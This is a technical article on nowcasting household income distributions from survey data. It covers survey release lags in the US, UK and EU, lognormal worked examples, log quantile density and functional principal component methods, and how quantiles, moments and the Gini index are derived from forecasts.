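# Nowcasting income distributions: forecasting quantiles, inequality indices and higher moments from survey data

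## What does it mean to nowcast an income distribution, and why is the mean not enough?

An income distribution describes how a country's households are spread across the range of incomes in a given period. Statistical offices measure it with large household surveys, whose results appear many months, and sometimes years, after the period they describe. Nowcasting means estimating a quantity for the current period before the official figure exists. Economists are used to nowcasting single numbers such as GDP growth, but nowcasting an income distribution means estimating the whole curve from the poorest households to the richest, along with features such as the median and the Gini index of inequality. The official US series of household incomes goes back to 1967, so a forecaster has only 59 yearly distributions to learn from.

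### How late the surveys are

The main US source is the Annual Social and Economic Supplement (ASEC), a set of extra questions in the monthly Current Population Survey. In February, March and April, interviewers ask about income in the previous calendar year. They approach about 90,000 addresses and cover more than 50 possible sources of income, according to the Census Bureau's fact sheet *Income, Poverty, and Health Insurance Coverage*. The Bureau releases the results in September. It published 2024 incomes on 9 September 2025 and 2025 incomes on 15 September 2026, the date it had announced (Census Bureau, 2026). The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) put the median for 2025 at $87,460.

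Marcellino, Renzetti and Tornese (2024) give a different release date in *Nowcasting distributions*, a central paper on the subject that nowcasts this same survey from quarterly economic data. They mistakenly write that the income data come out in March of the following year, probably because March is the middle month of the fieldwork. The difference matters to anyone running such a model in real time. Until 9 September 2025, the newest published distribution was for 2023, so a model that predicts 2025 partly from 2024 lacked one of its inputs for more than eight months of the year. With a March release, that input would have been available in spring. The later date also strengthens the case for nowcasting, because an early estimate stays useful for longer. The first official figures for 2025 came out eight and a half months after the year ended.

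Britain publishes income data more slowly and less regularly. De Polis, Koop and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Frequency Functional VARs for Nowcasting the Income Distribution in the UK*, put the average delay at about a year and a half, and give the example of 2018 incomes, which became available on 22 September 2020. Recent delays have ranged from 12 to 18 months. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published inequality figures for the year to March 2024 on 2 May 2025, after 13 months. It published the next year's figures, in *Average household income, UK* (2026), on 2 October 2026, after 18 months. When it cancelled the separate bulletin *Household income inequality, UK*, the ONS explained that it had suspended one of the two surveys behind the series and needed time to study how the smaller sample affected the results. The Department for Work and Pensions, which uses a different and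 larger survey, published its report for the year to March 2025, *Households Below Average Income* (2026), on 26 March 2026, after 12 months.

In the European Union the common source is EU-SILC, the EU statistics on income and living conditions. Each year's survey generally records incomes from the year before. Spain's statistical office, INE (2026), released its 2025 survey, with incomes from 2024, on 5 February 2026. Italy followed on 14 April but opened the individual household records to researchers only on 9 September (Istat, *EU-SILC Italian survey*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *Poverty risk persists in EU as nearly 1 in 5 affected* (2026) reported figures for the whole EU at the end of April. Published indicators therefore appeared 13 to 16 months after the end of the income year, and the Italian records after about 20 months. According to the OECD working paper *Nowcasting and provisional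 estimates of income inequality using microsimulation techniques*, the usual lag across OECD members is two to three years.

Much of this delay is hard to remove. People can't report a full year's income until the year ends, and Marcellino and colleagues note that it takes months to interview a large and varied sample about wages, self-employment income, benefits, interest and pensions.

The name for an estimate also depends on when it is made. For US incomes of 2025, an estimate made in 2024 is a forecast and one made during 2025 is a nowcast. One made between January and mid-September 2026, when the year was over but the data were still missing, is a backcast. Official usage is looser. In May 2026 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, issued "flash estimates" for incomes of 2025, and on 16 June the US Bureau of Economic Analysis published what it calls a National Nowcast of personal income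 growth in 2025. Both are backcasts in the strict sense. The US estimate came out three months before the ASEC. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation in Washington, highlighted its estimate that real income grew by 1.5% for the poorest fifth of households, compared with 2.1% overall.

### Describing a distribution

A forecaster who needed only the 2.1% would have a fairly easy job, because national accounts supply total income every quarter, and dividing it by the number of households gives a rough mean. No quarterly series contains the spread around that mean. Eurostat's *Flash estimates of income inequalities and poverty indicators for 2025* (2026) makes the same distinction between flash estimates of GDP, which the EU has had for a long time, and estimates of poverty and inequality, which require a model of the full range of incomes. For example, the British department counts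 a household as having relative low income if its income is below 60% of the median, so the poverty rate depends on the median and the number of households below that threshold, rather than on the mean.

Four curves describe a distribution. Let X be the income of a household picked at random.

The *cumulative distribution function* F(x) is the share of households with income at or below x. F(x) changes only if some households' incomes cross x.

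The *density* f(x) is the slope of F. It is high where many households have similar incomes, and the area under it between two incomes is the share of households with incomes in that range. It is never negative, and the total area under it is 1.

The *quantile function* Q(τ) is the inverse of F and gives the income below which a share τ of households falls. Q(0.5) is the median and Q(0.9) the 90th percentile. Each value depends only on the income at that rank.

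The *Lorenz curve* L(p) is the share of total income that the poorest share p of households receives. Shang (2025), in *Forecasting a time series of Lorenz curves*, writes it as

L(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q(τ) dτ / ∫₀¹ Q(τ) dτ

If the poorest 80% of households had 20% of all income, the Lorenz curve L(p) would equal 0.2 at p = 0.8. The denominator of L(p) is the mean, m, so the curve's slope at p is Q(p)/m, the income at that rank as a multiple of the mean. The curve depends only on relative incomes, so doubling everyone's income would leave it unchanged.

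Any one of F, f and Q determines the other two. The Lorenz curve omits the scale of incomes, so recovering Q from it also requires the mean. Summary measures discard much more information, and they differ in what they keep. In the table, E is the average over households and s is the standard deviation.

| Measure | Formula | What it responds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | s² = E[(X − m)²] | Squared distance from the mean, so chiefly the richest households; also rises when all incomes grow in proportion |
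| Coefficient of variation | s / m | The same distances relative to the mean; unaffected by proportional growth |
| Skewness | E[(X − m)³] / s³ | Lopsidedness; positive when the long tail lies on the high side |
| Kurtosis | E[(X − m)⁴] / s⁴ | Very extreme incomes; equals 3 for a normal distribution |
| Interquartile range | Q(0.75) − Q(0.25) | The width of the middle half, in money; nothing outside it |
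| Quintile share ratio | [1 − L(0.8)] / L(0.2) | Income of the richest fifth over that of the poorest fifth |
| Gini index | 2 ∫₀¹ [p − L(p)] dp | Every rank; a transfer of a given sum counts in proportion to the number of households ranked between giver and receiver |

The definition of income matters as much as the choice of measure. The headline US figures use household money income before tax. The ONS uses disposable income, which subtracts direct taxes and includes cash benefits, and adjusts it for household size. When the Census Bureau (2025) recalculated the 2024 US Gini index using income after tax, the result was 8.7% lower. Such choices may explain much of the gap between a US Gini near 0.49 and a British one near 0.33, so forecasters have to state which definition of income their nowcast uses.

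### One mean, two distributions

The lognormal distribution makes a convenient example. Incomes are lognormal if their logarithms follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Real incomes fit this only roughly, least of all at the top, but every measure above has a short formula. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

Q(τ) = exp(μ + σΦ⁻¹(τ))

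m = exp(μ + σ²/2)

L(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ)

The Gini index follows from an identity that Shang gives, G = 2p̄ − 1, where p̄ is the average rank of the household that receives a dollar picked at random from all income. Picking dollars instead of households favours the rich. Each household now counts in proportion to its income, and for a lognormal this moves the normal curve of log incomes up from mean μ to mean μ + σ² and leaves its variance alone. Let Y′ be the log income of the dollar's owner and Y that of a household picked in the ordinary way. The owner's average rank is the probability that Y is below Y′. The difference Y′ − Y is normal with mean σ² and variance 2σ², so this probability is Φ(σ²/(σ√2)), or Φ(σ/√2). Hence

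G = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1

and μ has dropped out. The other measures come from the averages of the powers of X, which are E[Xᵏ] = exp(kμ + k²σ²/2). Writing w for exp(σ²), the coefficient of variation is √(w − 1), the skewness (w + 2)√(w − 1) and the kurtosis w⁴ + 2w³ + 3w² − 3.

If σ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the mean stays at 50,000, μ must fall by 0.085.

| | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
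| Mean | 50,000 | 50,000 | none |
| 10th percentile | 13,020 | 10,520 | −19.2% |
| 25th percentile | 21,170 | 18,170 | −14.1% |
| Median | 36,310 | 33,350 | −8.1% |
| 75th percentile | 62,280 | 61,190 | −1.7% |
| 90th percentile | 101,220 | 105,680 | +4.4% |
| 99th percentile | 233,480 | 270,630 | +15.9% |
| Interquartile range | 41,110 | 43,020 | +4.6% |
| Gini index | 0.428 | 0.475 | +11% |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.95 | 1.12 | +18% |
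| Skewness | 3.7 | 4.7 | +29% |
| Quintile share ratio | 9.6 | 12.8 | +34% |
| Variance (billions) | 2.24 | 3.12 | +39% |
| Kurtosis | 34 | 60 | +76% |

Incomes fall at every rank up to about the 80th percentile and rise above it, but even a perfect forecast of the mean would show no change. All the measures in the lower part of the table rise, since one parameter drives them all, but the interquartile range barely changes while the kurtosis nearly doubles. Forecasting "inequality" well therefore means forecasting a particular feature of it well, and a model may do that for the middle half of households but fail for the top 1%.

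A single parameter cannot describe how real income distributions change. In 2024 the US 90th percentile rose by 4.2% while the 10th and 50th stayed about the same, as the broadcaster KELO reported from the Census release. In 2025 the middle gained on both ends. The median rose by 2.6% and the 90th percentile by 1.7%, with no significant change at the 10th, according to Contreras (2026), in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*. A lognormal with a shifting σ cannot produce the 2025 pattern, because its gap between the median and the 90th percentile, in logs, always equals its gap between the 10th percentile and the median.

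A single inequality index is not enough either. The US Gini index fell in 2022, but as the Census Bureau (2023) explained, the index does not show how a fall came about. The percentiles show that inequality fell because the better-off became poorer. Real income at the 90th percentile dropped by 5.5%, from $228,600 to $216,000, while the 10th percentile did not change significantly.

For the year to March 2025, the British report *Households Below Average Income* found the largest income gains in the middle of the distribution and smaller ones at both ends. The ONS found that the overall median rose by 3.5%, while the median rose by 5.6% for the poorest fifth and 5.0% for the richest. These patterns are nearly opposite, yet both sources reported a stable Gini index of about 33%. The ONS considers its changes by fifths broadly consistent with the other series, and survey error may account for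 part of the gap. Even so, a forecaster who predicted the Gini index exactly could not have used it to distinguish between the two patterns.

### Two meanings of "density forecast"

In most of economics, a density forecast concerns one number. For example, a central bank that publishes a density for next year's GDP growth is giving the probability that growth will fall below zero, the probability that it will exceed 2%, and so on, but growth will turn out to be a single figure.

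The density of incomes, by contrast, describes how incomes differ across households. If 20% of its area lies below 25,000, then one household in five has less than 25,000. This spread is a fact about households rather than a measure of uncertainty, so it remains after the survey comes out. De Polis and colleagues stress this point when they choose how to measure accuracy, since their target is the whole distribution of earnings, "not a single realization". This second kind of forecast is a forecast of a cross-sectional distribution, meaning the distribution across households at one time.

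Such a forecast is uncertain because nobody knows beforehand which income distribution the survey will show. The full forecast is therefore a probability distribution over income distributions. In practice, a computer can draw, say, a thousand candidate income distributions from the model, each with its own median and Gini index. If 900 of them have a Gini index between 0.48 and 0.49, that range shows how uncertain the forecast is, whereas the value 0.48 measures inequality among households.

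Confusing forecast uncertainty with income inequality causes measurable errors. Suppose a forecaster is sure that incomes are lognormal with σ = 0.8 but gives even odds to a mean of 45,000 and a mean of 55,000. Both distributions have a Gini index of 0.428, so the forecast of the index should be 0.428 with certainty. If the forecaster instead averages the two densities and computes the index from the result, it comes out at 0.431, because uncertainty about the mean is now counted as inequality among households. The error of 0.003 is about the same size as the actual change in the US Gini index between 2022 and 2023, from 0.488 to 0.485 in Census Bureau tables.

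## How can a distribution be reduced to a few numbers that a model can forecast?

Most forecasting models work with a handful of numbers. A regression forecasts a variable as a constant plus a weighted sum of other variables, and a vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several variables at once, using the past values of all of them. An income distribution, however, is a whole curve, and using these models to forecast its height at each income often produces a curve that cannot be a distribution.

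### What goes wrong with weighted sums

Some economists have forecast densities directly. Chaudhuri, Kim and Shin (2016), in *Forecasting Distribution of Inflation Rates*, estimated the density of inflation rates across sectors of the UK economy for every month from January 1997 to September 2013, and forecast the next month's density as

f̂ₜ₊₁ = f̄ + A(fₜ − f̄)

Here f̄ is the average density, and A is like a regression coefficient, but for curves. It determines how much of this month's deviation from the average carries over to the next month. The plain model forecast national inflation rather poorly, and a version that uses month-to-month changes did much better.

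Such equations can produce forecast densities that fall below zero. Suppose that incomes are lognormal with σ = 0.8 and that every income rises by 65% over a decade, which raises μ by 0.5. A forecaster who expects the density to change by the same amount again computes 2f₁ − f₀, where f₀ is the density at the start of the decade and f₁ the density at the end. The area under this curve is still 1, but the curve is negative at every income below 53% of the starting median, because the density there fell by more than half. A common repair is to set the negative values to zero and rescale the rest. Here the positive part has an area of 1.06, so it must be scaled down by about 5%. The repaired forecast then has no households in a range that held 8% of them at the end of the decade.

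The area under the forecast density can also differ from 1, and generally does if the forecaster uses different predictors at different incomes. It stays at 1 if the forecaster runs the same least-squares regression, with the same predictors and a constant, at every income.

Quantile forecasts have a different problem, which is that they can cross. Suppose separate regressions on the unemployment rate u, in percent, give Q(0.10) = 16,000 − 500u and Q(0.12) = 18,000 − 900u. At 6% unemployment the forecasts are 13,000 and 12,600, which is impossible because the 12th percentile of income can't be lower than the 10th. Lorenz curves must also satisfy shape constraints, and Bongiorno and Goia (2019) warn against applying linear methods to them without transforming them first.

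### Taking logarithms of the density

A logarithm can have any value, positive or negative. One remedy is therefore to forecast log f(x) and take the exponential of the result, which is always positive. To get from a curve to a few numbers, the forecaster writes the log density as a weighted sum of fixed curves,

log f(x) = b₁B₁(x) + … + b_J B_J(x) + constant

The fixed curves B are often splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. Only the J weights need to be forecast, because the constant is then whatever makes the area under the density equal 1.

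In the example of growing incomes, extrapolating the log densities gives 2 log f₁ − log f₀. Its exponential is proportional to a lognormal density with μ another 0.5 higher, which is what a forecaster would want. The area under this exponential is 1.48, so it has to be rescaled to integrate to 1.

The *centred log-ratio* removes the arbitrary constant in advance, by subtracting the average of the log density over the range of incomes. If the range has length A,

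β(x) = log f(x) − (1/A) ∫ log f(u) du

and the way back is f(x) = exp β(x) / ∫ exp β(u) du. The transformation comes from compositional data analysis, the statistics of shares that add up to a fixed total, such as the chemical elements in a rock sample. Kokoszka, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting of density functions with an application to cross-sectional and intraday returns*, used it to forecast densities of stock returns, after first dividing each period's density by the geometric mean of all periods' densities. They also tried the plain log density without any rescaling. That keeps the forecast positive but doesn't force its area to equal 1.

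Both versions have problems at income levels with few households. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every year's density must be positive over the same range of incomes, but the highest income in a survey changes from year to year. In the upper tail, a handful of respondents can double the estimated density, and on the log scale this counts as much as a doubling in the middle of the distribution.

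### The log quantile density

The quantile function has only one constraint, which is that it cannot fall as τ rises. By definition F(Q(τ)) = τ. Differentiating both sides gives f(Q(τ)) Q′(τ) = 1, and therefore

Q′(τ) = 1 / f(Q(τ))

Divided by 100, the slope Q′(τ) is roughly the gap in money between one percentile and the next. The gap is wide where few households have similar incomes. It must be positive, and taking its logarithm removes this last constraint. The result is the log quantile density (LQD):

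q(τ) = log Q′(τ) = −log f(Q(τ))

To return to incomes, the forecaster takes the exponential of q and adds up the gaps from some starting rank τ₀:

Q(τ) = Q(τ₀) + ∫ exp(q(s)) ds, with s running from τ₀ to τ

Since exp(q) is always positive, Q rises for any forecast of q. The area needs no correction either, because ranks run from 0 to 1 in every year.

The exponential distribution with mean m makes a short worked example. Its distribution function is F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/m), so

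Q(τ) = −m log(1 − τ)

Q′(τ) = m / (1 − τ)

q(τ) = log m − log(1 − τ)

At x = Q(τ), the density f(x) = exp(−x/m)/m equals (1 − τ)/m, and minus its logarithm is the same q as above. If m is 50,000, the quantile function rises at a rate of 500 per percentile at the bottom, 1,000 at the median, 5,000 at the 90th percentile and 50,000 at the 99th. As τ approaches 1, q grows without limit.

Multiplying all incomes by a constant c turns Q into cQ and Q′ into cQ′, so q becomes q + log c. A proportional change in incomes therefore shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. For example, a 3% rise in every income adds about 0.03 to q at every rank.

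Adding a constant a to all incomes turns Q into Q + a but leaves its slope Q′, and therefore q, unchanged. If incomes in one country are 10,000 higher at every quantile than in another, the two countries have the same LQD. The LQD gives the gaps between incomes but not their level, so a forecaster must get Q(τ₀) from another source.

### Supplying the location

Petersen and Müller (2016), in *Functional data analysis for density functions by transformation to a Hilbert space*, argued for using the LQD in this kind of analysis. They assumed that all densities cover the same known range, which they set to [0, 1]. Then Q(0) = 0, and dividing Q by Q(1) makes the forecast end at 1. This would not work for incomes that grow, because proportional growth appears as a uniform shift in q, which the division cancels.

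Kokoszka and colleagues needed a version for ranges that change from month to month. They forecast the curve q and, with an ordinary time-series model, the share of returns below zero, F(0). They could use zero because stock returns nearly always include both gains and losses. If the forecast share is c, then Q(c) = 0, and integrating q outwards from rank c gives every other quantile. They note that a forecaster could instead use F(x₀) for another value x₀ inside every period's range, or Q(s₀) for a fixed rank s₀, which works even if the ranges don't overlap.

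The overlap can be missing in practice. *Do Professional Forecasters' Phillips Curves Incorporate the Beliefs of Others?* (Clements and Wang, 2023) transformed the distributions of US professional forecasters' inflation predictions between 1981 and 2022 and found no value common to all of them. This was not a problem there because the LQD was used only as a predictor and never had to be converted back to a density.

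F(0) would be a poor choice for household incomes, because few are below zero. The median, Q(0.5), is more natural, because statistical offices publish it and a regression can forecast it. But an error in the forecast median shifts every forecast income by the same amount. If the median is forecast 1,000 too low, incomes of 13,000 and 101,000 are both forecast 1,000 too low, which distorts relative incomes and hence the Gini index.

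### Working with quantile functions as they are

Another group of methods leaves the quantile function untransformed and restricts the arithmetic. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions measures how far apart their quantile functions are:

W² = ∫ [Q₁(τ) − Q₂(τ)]² dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

If two quantile functions rise, so does any average of them with positive weights. Averaging quantile functions also preserves the shape of a distribution better than averaging densities. In the earlier example, the forecaster gave even odds to mean incomes of 45,000 and 55,000. Averaging the two quantile functions would have given a lognormal distribution with a mean of 50,000 and a Gini index of 0.428, without the spurious extra inequality.

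*Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting* (2026) builds a forecasting method with a single parameter on this principle. After each new observation, the forecast moves a fraction θ of the way towards it:

Q̂ₜ₊₁(τ) = (1 − θ)Q̂ₜ(τ) + θQₜ(τ)

In the paper's applications, which include daily distributions of stock-index returns, this method forecast one step ahead more accurately than autoregressive and regression-based methods. It handles trends poorly, because a forecast that averages past years will be too low if incomes rise every year. *Distributional Holt-Winters* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a trend, represented by an increasing function that turns each income into another. The function might raise all incomes by 3%, or stretch only the top of the distribution. Because it is increasing, households keep their order and quantiles cannot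 cross. On data for subway ridership, electricity use and retail turnover, the method had lower average errors than the distributional and seasonal methods it was compared with.

These smoothing methods use only past distributions, but a nowcaster also wants to use this year's data on jobs and wages. A regression on such data may have negative weights, which can make untransformed quantile functions cross, whereas the LQD allows any weights.

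### Functional principal components, step by step

The LQD removes the constraints but is still a whole curve. Functional principal component analysis (FPCA) describes a set of curves by their average and a few main patterns of variation. The number that gives the strength of a pattern in a particular year is that year's *score*. Marcellino and colleagues apply it to US household incomes in these steps:

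1. Smooth each year's data. A kernel density estimator puts a small bump at each household's income and adds the bumps up: f̂(x) = (1/nh) Σ w((x − xᵢ)/h), where n is the number of households, w is the shape of the bump and h its width.
2. Compute q(τ) = −log f̂(Q(τ)) on a grid of ranks. With 59 years and the 99 percentiles as the grid, this makes a table of 5,841 numbers, one row per year.
3. Average the rows to get the mean curve μ̂(τ), and subtract it from each row. Call the result M.
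4. Take the singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the patterns h₁(τ), h₂(τ) and so on, each of them a curve over ranks. The diagonal of S holds their overall sizes d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ …
5. Keep the K largest patterns.
6. Read off the scores. The score of pattern k in year t is yₜₖ = dₖUₜₖ, which is the same as multiplying that year's row of M by the pattern, rank by rank, and adding up.

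The rebuilt curve is

qₜ(τ) ≈ μ̂(τ) + yₜ₁h₁(τ) + … + yₜₖh_K(τ)

No other set of K patterns comes closer to the rows of M in squared error. The model then forecasts K scores instead of 99 points, and the same formula turns the forecast scores back into a curve. The layout in step 4 matters for anyone following the paper's own description. Marcellino and colleagues put the years in columns but still take the patterns from V, although this layout puts the patterns in U.

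Surveys don't sample every kind of household at the same rate, so the bumps in step 1 should carry survey weights. *On the Evolution of the United Kingdom Price Distributions* (Chu, Huynh and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this for a stratified sample of shop prices. Without the weights, the patterns would partly reflect changes in the sampling scheme.

Lognormal incomes show what patterns and scores can look like. Writing z for Φ⁻¹(τ), the LQD of a lognormal is

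q(τ) = μ + log σ + σz + z²/2 + ½ log 2π

Only the level, μ + log σ, and the tilt, σ, vary over time in this formula. A change in the level moves the whole curve up or down, while a rise in σ tilts it, widening the gaps between neighbouring percentiles at the top and narrowing them at the bottom. Two scores therefore describe any series of lognormal distributions exactly, however far μ and σ move. When σ rose from 0.8 to 0.9 with an unchanged mean, in the table of the previous section, the level rose by 0.033 and the tilt by 0.1, which together widened the gap between neighbouring percentiles by 17% at the 90th and narrowed it by 9% at the 10th. Raw densities can't be described this way, because no weighted sum of a few fixed curves can reproduce a hump that moves sideways by any distance.

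The term z²/2 makes the curve U-shaped, with its lowest point at the most common income and both ends rising to infinity. Clements and Wang saw the same U shape in their inflation forecasts. Because q is infinite wherever the density is zero, they removed outliers at the 1% level in each quarter. Doing this with incomes has a serious drawback, because the richest 1% have a large effect on the variance and an even larger one on the kurtosis.

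### Choosing K, and what truncation loses

The usual rule is to keep enough patterns to explain a chosen share of the total variation, where pattern k explains a share of dₖ²/Σd². Kokoszka and colleagues set the threshold at 85% for the centred log-ratio.

This rule can fail badly for incomes. Suppose nominal incomes are lognormal and grow by about 4% a year for 59 years, while σ wanders between 0.8 and 0.9 without a trend. The level of the LQD then ranges over 2.3 and the tilt over only 0.1. The level accounts for about 99.8% of the squared variation, so even a 99% threshold would keep only one pattern. With K = 1, a rise in σ from 0.8 to 0.9 at a constant mean would look like a 3.3% rise in every income. Even if the score were forecast perfectly, the forecast Gini index would stay at 0.428 when the true index had risen to 0.475. Adjusting incomes for inflation helps, but real growth still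 raises the first pattern's share of the variation. Dividing each year's incomes by their mean or median, and forecasting that mean or median separately, addresses the problem more directly.

Shares of variation in q have another drawback. Every rank counts equally, so the top 1% of households make up 1% of the total. But an error of 0.1 in q changes the gap between incomes by about 10%, and in the exponential example that means 50 per percentile at the bottom and 5,000 at the 99th. Petersen and Müller propose measuring the loss after the return to distributions. Let d be a chosen distance between distributions, f* the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to all the others, and f_K the version rebuilt from K patterns. The share explained is then

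1 − E[d(f, f_K)²] / E[d(f, f*)²]

and K is the smallest number that takes it above the threshold. With the Wasserstein distance the errors are in money, so the top of the distribution counts for much more.

Chu and colleagues instead choose the number of components by forecasting performance. In their data, over 26 million British price quotes from 1996 to 2015, the first three components explained only about 10% of the variation in price distributions and 8% of that in distributions of price changes. Even so, their forecasts one and three months ahead compared favourably with the no-change forecast. Components that explain a lot of the variance may be mostly noise, and smaller ones may be easy to predict. Forecasting performance is therefore the better guide for a nowcaster in principle, though 59 yearly distributions leave few years to test it on.

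Keeping many patterns doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds another series to forecast. In the model of Marcellino and colleagues, every extra quarterly indicator with a year of data adds 4K coefficients.

### From British incomes to stock returns

The use of FPCA on densities began with household incomes. Kneip and Utikal (1999), in *Inference for density families using functional principal component analysis*, studied yearly samples of British households from 1968 to 1988, and Petersen and Müller regard theirs as probably the first functional analysis of a sample of densities. They worked with raw densities:

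fₜ = f̄ + θₜ₁g₁ + … + θₜ_L g_L

where the g are fixed curves and the θ are scores. As Chu and colleagues restate the method, it starts from a table with one row and one column per year, whose entries are ∫(fₜ − f̄)(fₛ − f̄)dx, possibly with a weighting function. The eigenvectors of this table give the scores, and weighted sums of the yearly densities then give the curves g. For 21 years of data the table is only 21 by 21, however fine the grid of incomes.

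Kneip and Utikal used the scores to trace how the distributions of income and age changed together, and developed a theory for inferring L, the number of components required. Utikal and Kneip later extended the analysis to joint densities of income and age up to 1995 in *Time Trends in the Joint Distributions of Income and Age*.

Raw densities have an advantage when the population is a mixture of groups. Suppose it consists of four groups, such as pensioners and three kinds of worker, each with an income density that never changes. If only the sizes of the groups change, three components describe every year's density exactly. The LQD of such a mixture has no equally simple form. Raw densities therefore suit changes in the population's composition, while the LQD suits changes in incomes themselves, but in practice both happen at once.

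Petersen and Müller's objection to raw densities concerns the second kind of change. They prove that every component of a set of raw densities has a total area of zero, so adding a component keeps the density's area at 1. But a component with zero area must be negative somewhere, and a large enough score makes the density negative.

They tested the point on simulated data. Each run had 50 normal densities, cut off at fixed limits, that differed in spread, location or both. They allowed one component in the first two cases and two in the last, and compared raw densities (with negative values removed), the LQD, and a method based on square roots of densities. Over 200 runs, the LQD explained the largest share of the variation in all three cases, and its advantage was clearest where locations differed. The design partly explains this result, because the LQD works best when a single hump moves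 and stretches, and no simulation mixed fixed groups in changing proportions.

Their real data came from brain scans of 68 people with Alzheimer's disease. They estimated a density of correlations between signals in one brain region for each person, then used the components to predict a cognitive test score for 65 of them. With three components, the mean squared prediction error was 0.169 for the LQD and 0.193 for raw densities. Adding components made the raw-density predictions steadily worse, while the LQD predictions improved up to the third component.

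The theory behind the method assumes that the densities are independent and stay above some positive minimum over a common range. However, each year's income distribution closely resembles the previous year's, and its density falls towards zero in the upper tail. Marcellino and colleagues cite Petersen and Müller for the consistency of their estimates, but that result doesn't cover such data without further argument.

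Kokoszka and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of forecasting methods, using financial data. Two of their data sets contain monthly returns across companies from April 2004 to December 2017, one for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and one for the S&P 500. The other two contain five-minute returns within each of 305 trading days in 2009 and 2010, one for the Brazilian Bovespa index and one for XLK, a fund of US technology shares. The researchers re-estimated every model as new data came in and made 55 monthly and 102 daily forecasts, each one step ahead.

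The LQD and the two versions of the log-ratio method were compared with two other methods. Horta and Ziegelmann's method forecasts the components of raw densities with a VAR, then removes negative values and rescales. The other method fits a skewed t distribution to each period and forecasts its four parameters. The table shows errors as a percentage of those of Horta and Ziegelmann's method, for one of the two smoothing kernels. The absolute gap adds up the differences between the forecast and observed densities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also depends on their ratio, so it penalises misjudged tails more heavily.

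| Data | Absolute gap: LQD | Log-ratio | Skewed t | Kullback–Leibler: LQD | Log-ratio | Skewed t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dow Jones | 95 | 98 | 188 | 80 | 48 | 106 |
| S&P 500 | 97 | 96 | 164 | 67 | 48 | 107 |
| Bovespa | 96 | 101 | 218 | 72 | 61 | 79 |
| XLK | 93 | 221 | 224 | 67 | 179 | 83 |

The LQD beats raw densities by only 3% to 7% when measured by the absolute gap. Its advantage is much larger under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but by that measure the log-ratio does better still on three of the four data sets and fails badly on the fourth, XLK. The LQD's main strength in these results is that it never does badly. Four parameters were too few to match the shapes of these densities, so a lognormal, which has only two, may be too simple for forecasting incomes.

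Kokoszka and colleagues made 48 comparisons, using two kernels and six accuracy measures. The LQD was best in 25 and one of the log-ratio versions in 17. They also applied a statistical test that keeps all the methods it cannot distinguish from the best. It kept the LQD in 24 cases, the two log-ratio versions in 14 and 13, Horta and Ziegelmann's method in 5 and the skewed t in 2. They recommend the LQD as the first choice for returns but add that the ranking may differ for other kinds of data.

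The result for returns could well be different for incomes. One month's returns are little help in forecasting the next month's, whereas this year's income distribution looks much like last year's, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Kokoszka and colleagues did not include that forecast in their comparison.

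## How are quantiles, moments and the Gini index read off a forecast distribution?

The models described so far forecast K scores, but their users want a median, a 10th percentile or a Gini index. Converting the scores into these statistics takes only ordinary calculus, but a score forecast that looks reasonable can give implausible top incomes, and the same set of forecasts can give several different Gini indices.

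### From scores to incomes

The forecast scores are used to rebuild the LQD, q̂(τ), whose exponential is the slope of the quantile function. Integrating this slope outwards from the forecast median gives the quantile function Q̂(τ). The algorithm of Kokoszka and colleagues then computes the density at each income Q̂(τ) as exp(−q̂(τ)), and interpolates if the density is needed at evenly spaced incomes.

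The quantile function Q gives the moments without the density, because the average of the kth power of income is E[Xᵏ] = ∫₀¹ Q(τ)ᵏ dτ, where τ is the income rank.

For the Gini index there is a formula that uses the LQD directly. Pick two households at random. Half the average difference between their incomes equals the Gini index times the mean, Gm. The small gap in income at rank τ counts towards the difference only if one household ranks below τ and the other above it, which has probability 2τ(1 − τ). Adding up the gaps gives

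G = (1/m) ∫ τ(1 − τ) exp(q(τ)) dτ

For the exponential distribution, exp(q(τ)) is m/(1 − τ), so the integral is m/2 and G = 0.5. The integral depends only on the scores, so the location of the distribution affects G only through the mean m.

Patterns that fit the LQD as closely as possible may not fit the distribution closely once the LQD is converted back. Huber, Marcellino and Tornese (2024), in *The Distributional Effects of Economic Uncertainty*, measured this loss of accuracy on distributions simulated from three models. They extracted patterns from 80% of the distributions, used them to approximate the other 20%, and repeated this 100 times. With three patterns, the squared error in the density was 2.1, 12.8 and 2.4 times as large for the LQD as for raw densities in the three models, though always smaller than for log densities. The LQD did best in Petersen and Müller's simulations,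 which contained more sideways movement. Squared density error also gives little weight to the sparsely populated top, so these ratios are a poor guide to errors in high incomes.

### Why errors grow towards the top

An error of e in the score of pattern k changes q by e·hₖ(τ), which multiplies the gap between neighbouring incomes by exp(e·hₖ(τ)). If q is 1 too high, the gap is 2.7 times as wide as it should be. Quantiles are sums of these gaps, so the error in any quantile above the median includes the errors in all the gaps between the median and that quantile.

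Take lognormal incomes with σ = 0.8 and a mean of 50,000, whose LQD has a level and a tilt. Suppose the forecaster gets the median M and the level right but puts the tilt at b instead of 0.8. Integrating gives

Q̂(τ) = M + 0.8M [exp(bz) − 1] / b

where z is again Φ⁻¹(τ).

| Forecast tilt b | 10th percentile | 90th | 99th | 99.9th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (correct) | 13,000 | 101,200 | 233,500 | 430,200 |
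| 1.0 | 15,300 | 111,900 | 304,700 | 645,800 |
| 1.3 | 18,200 | 132,200 | 473,800 | 1,255,100 |
| 1.8 | 21,800 | 182,200 | 1,082,800 | 4,223,000 |

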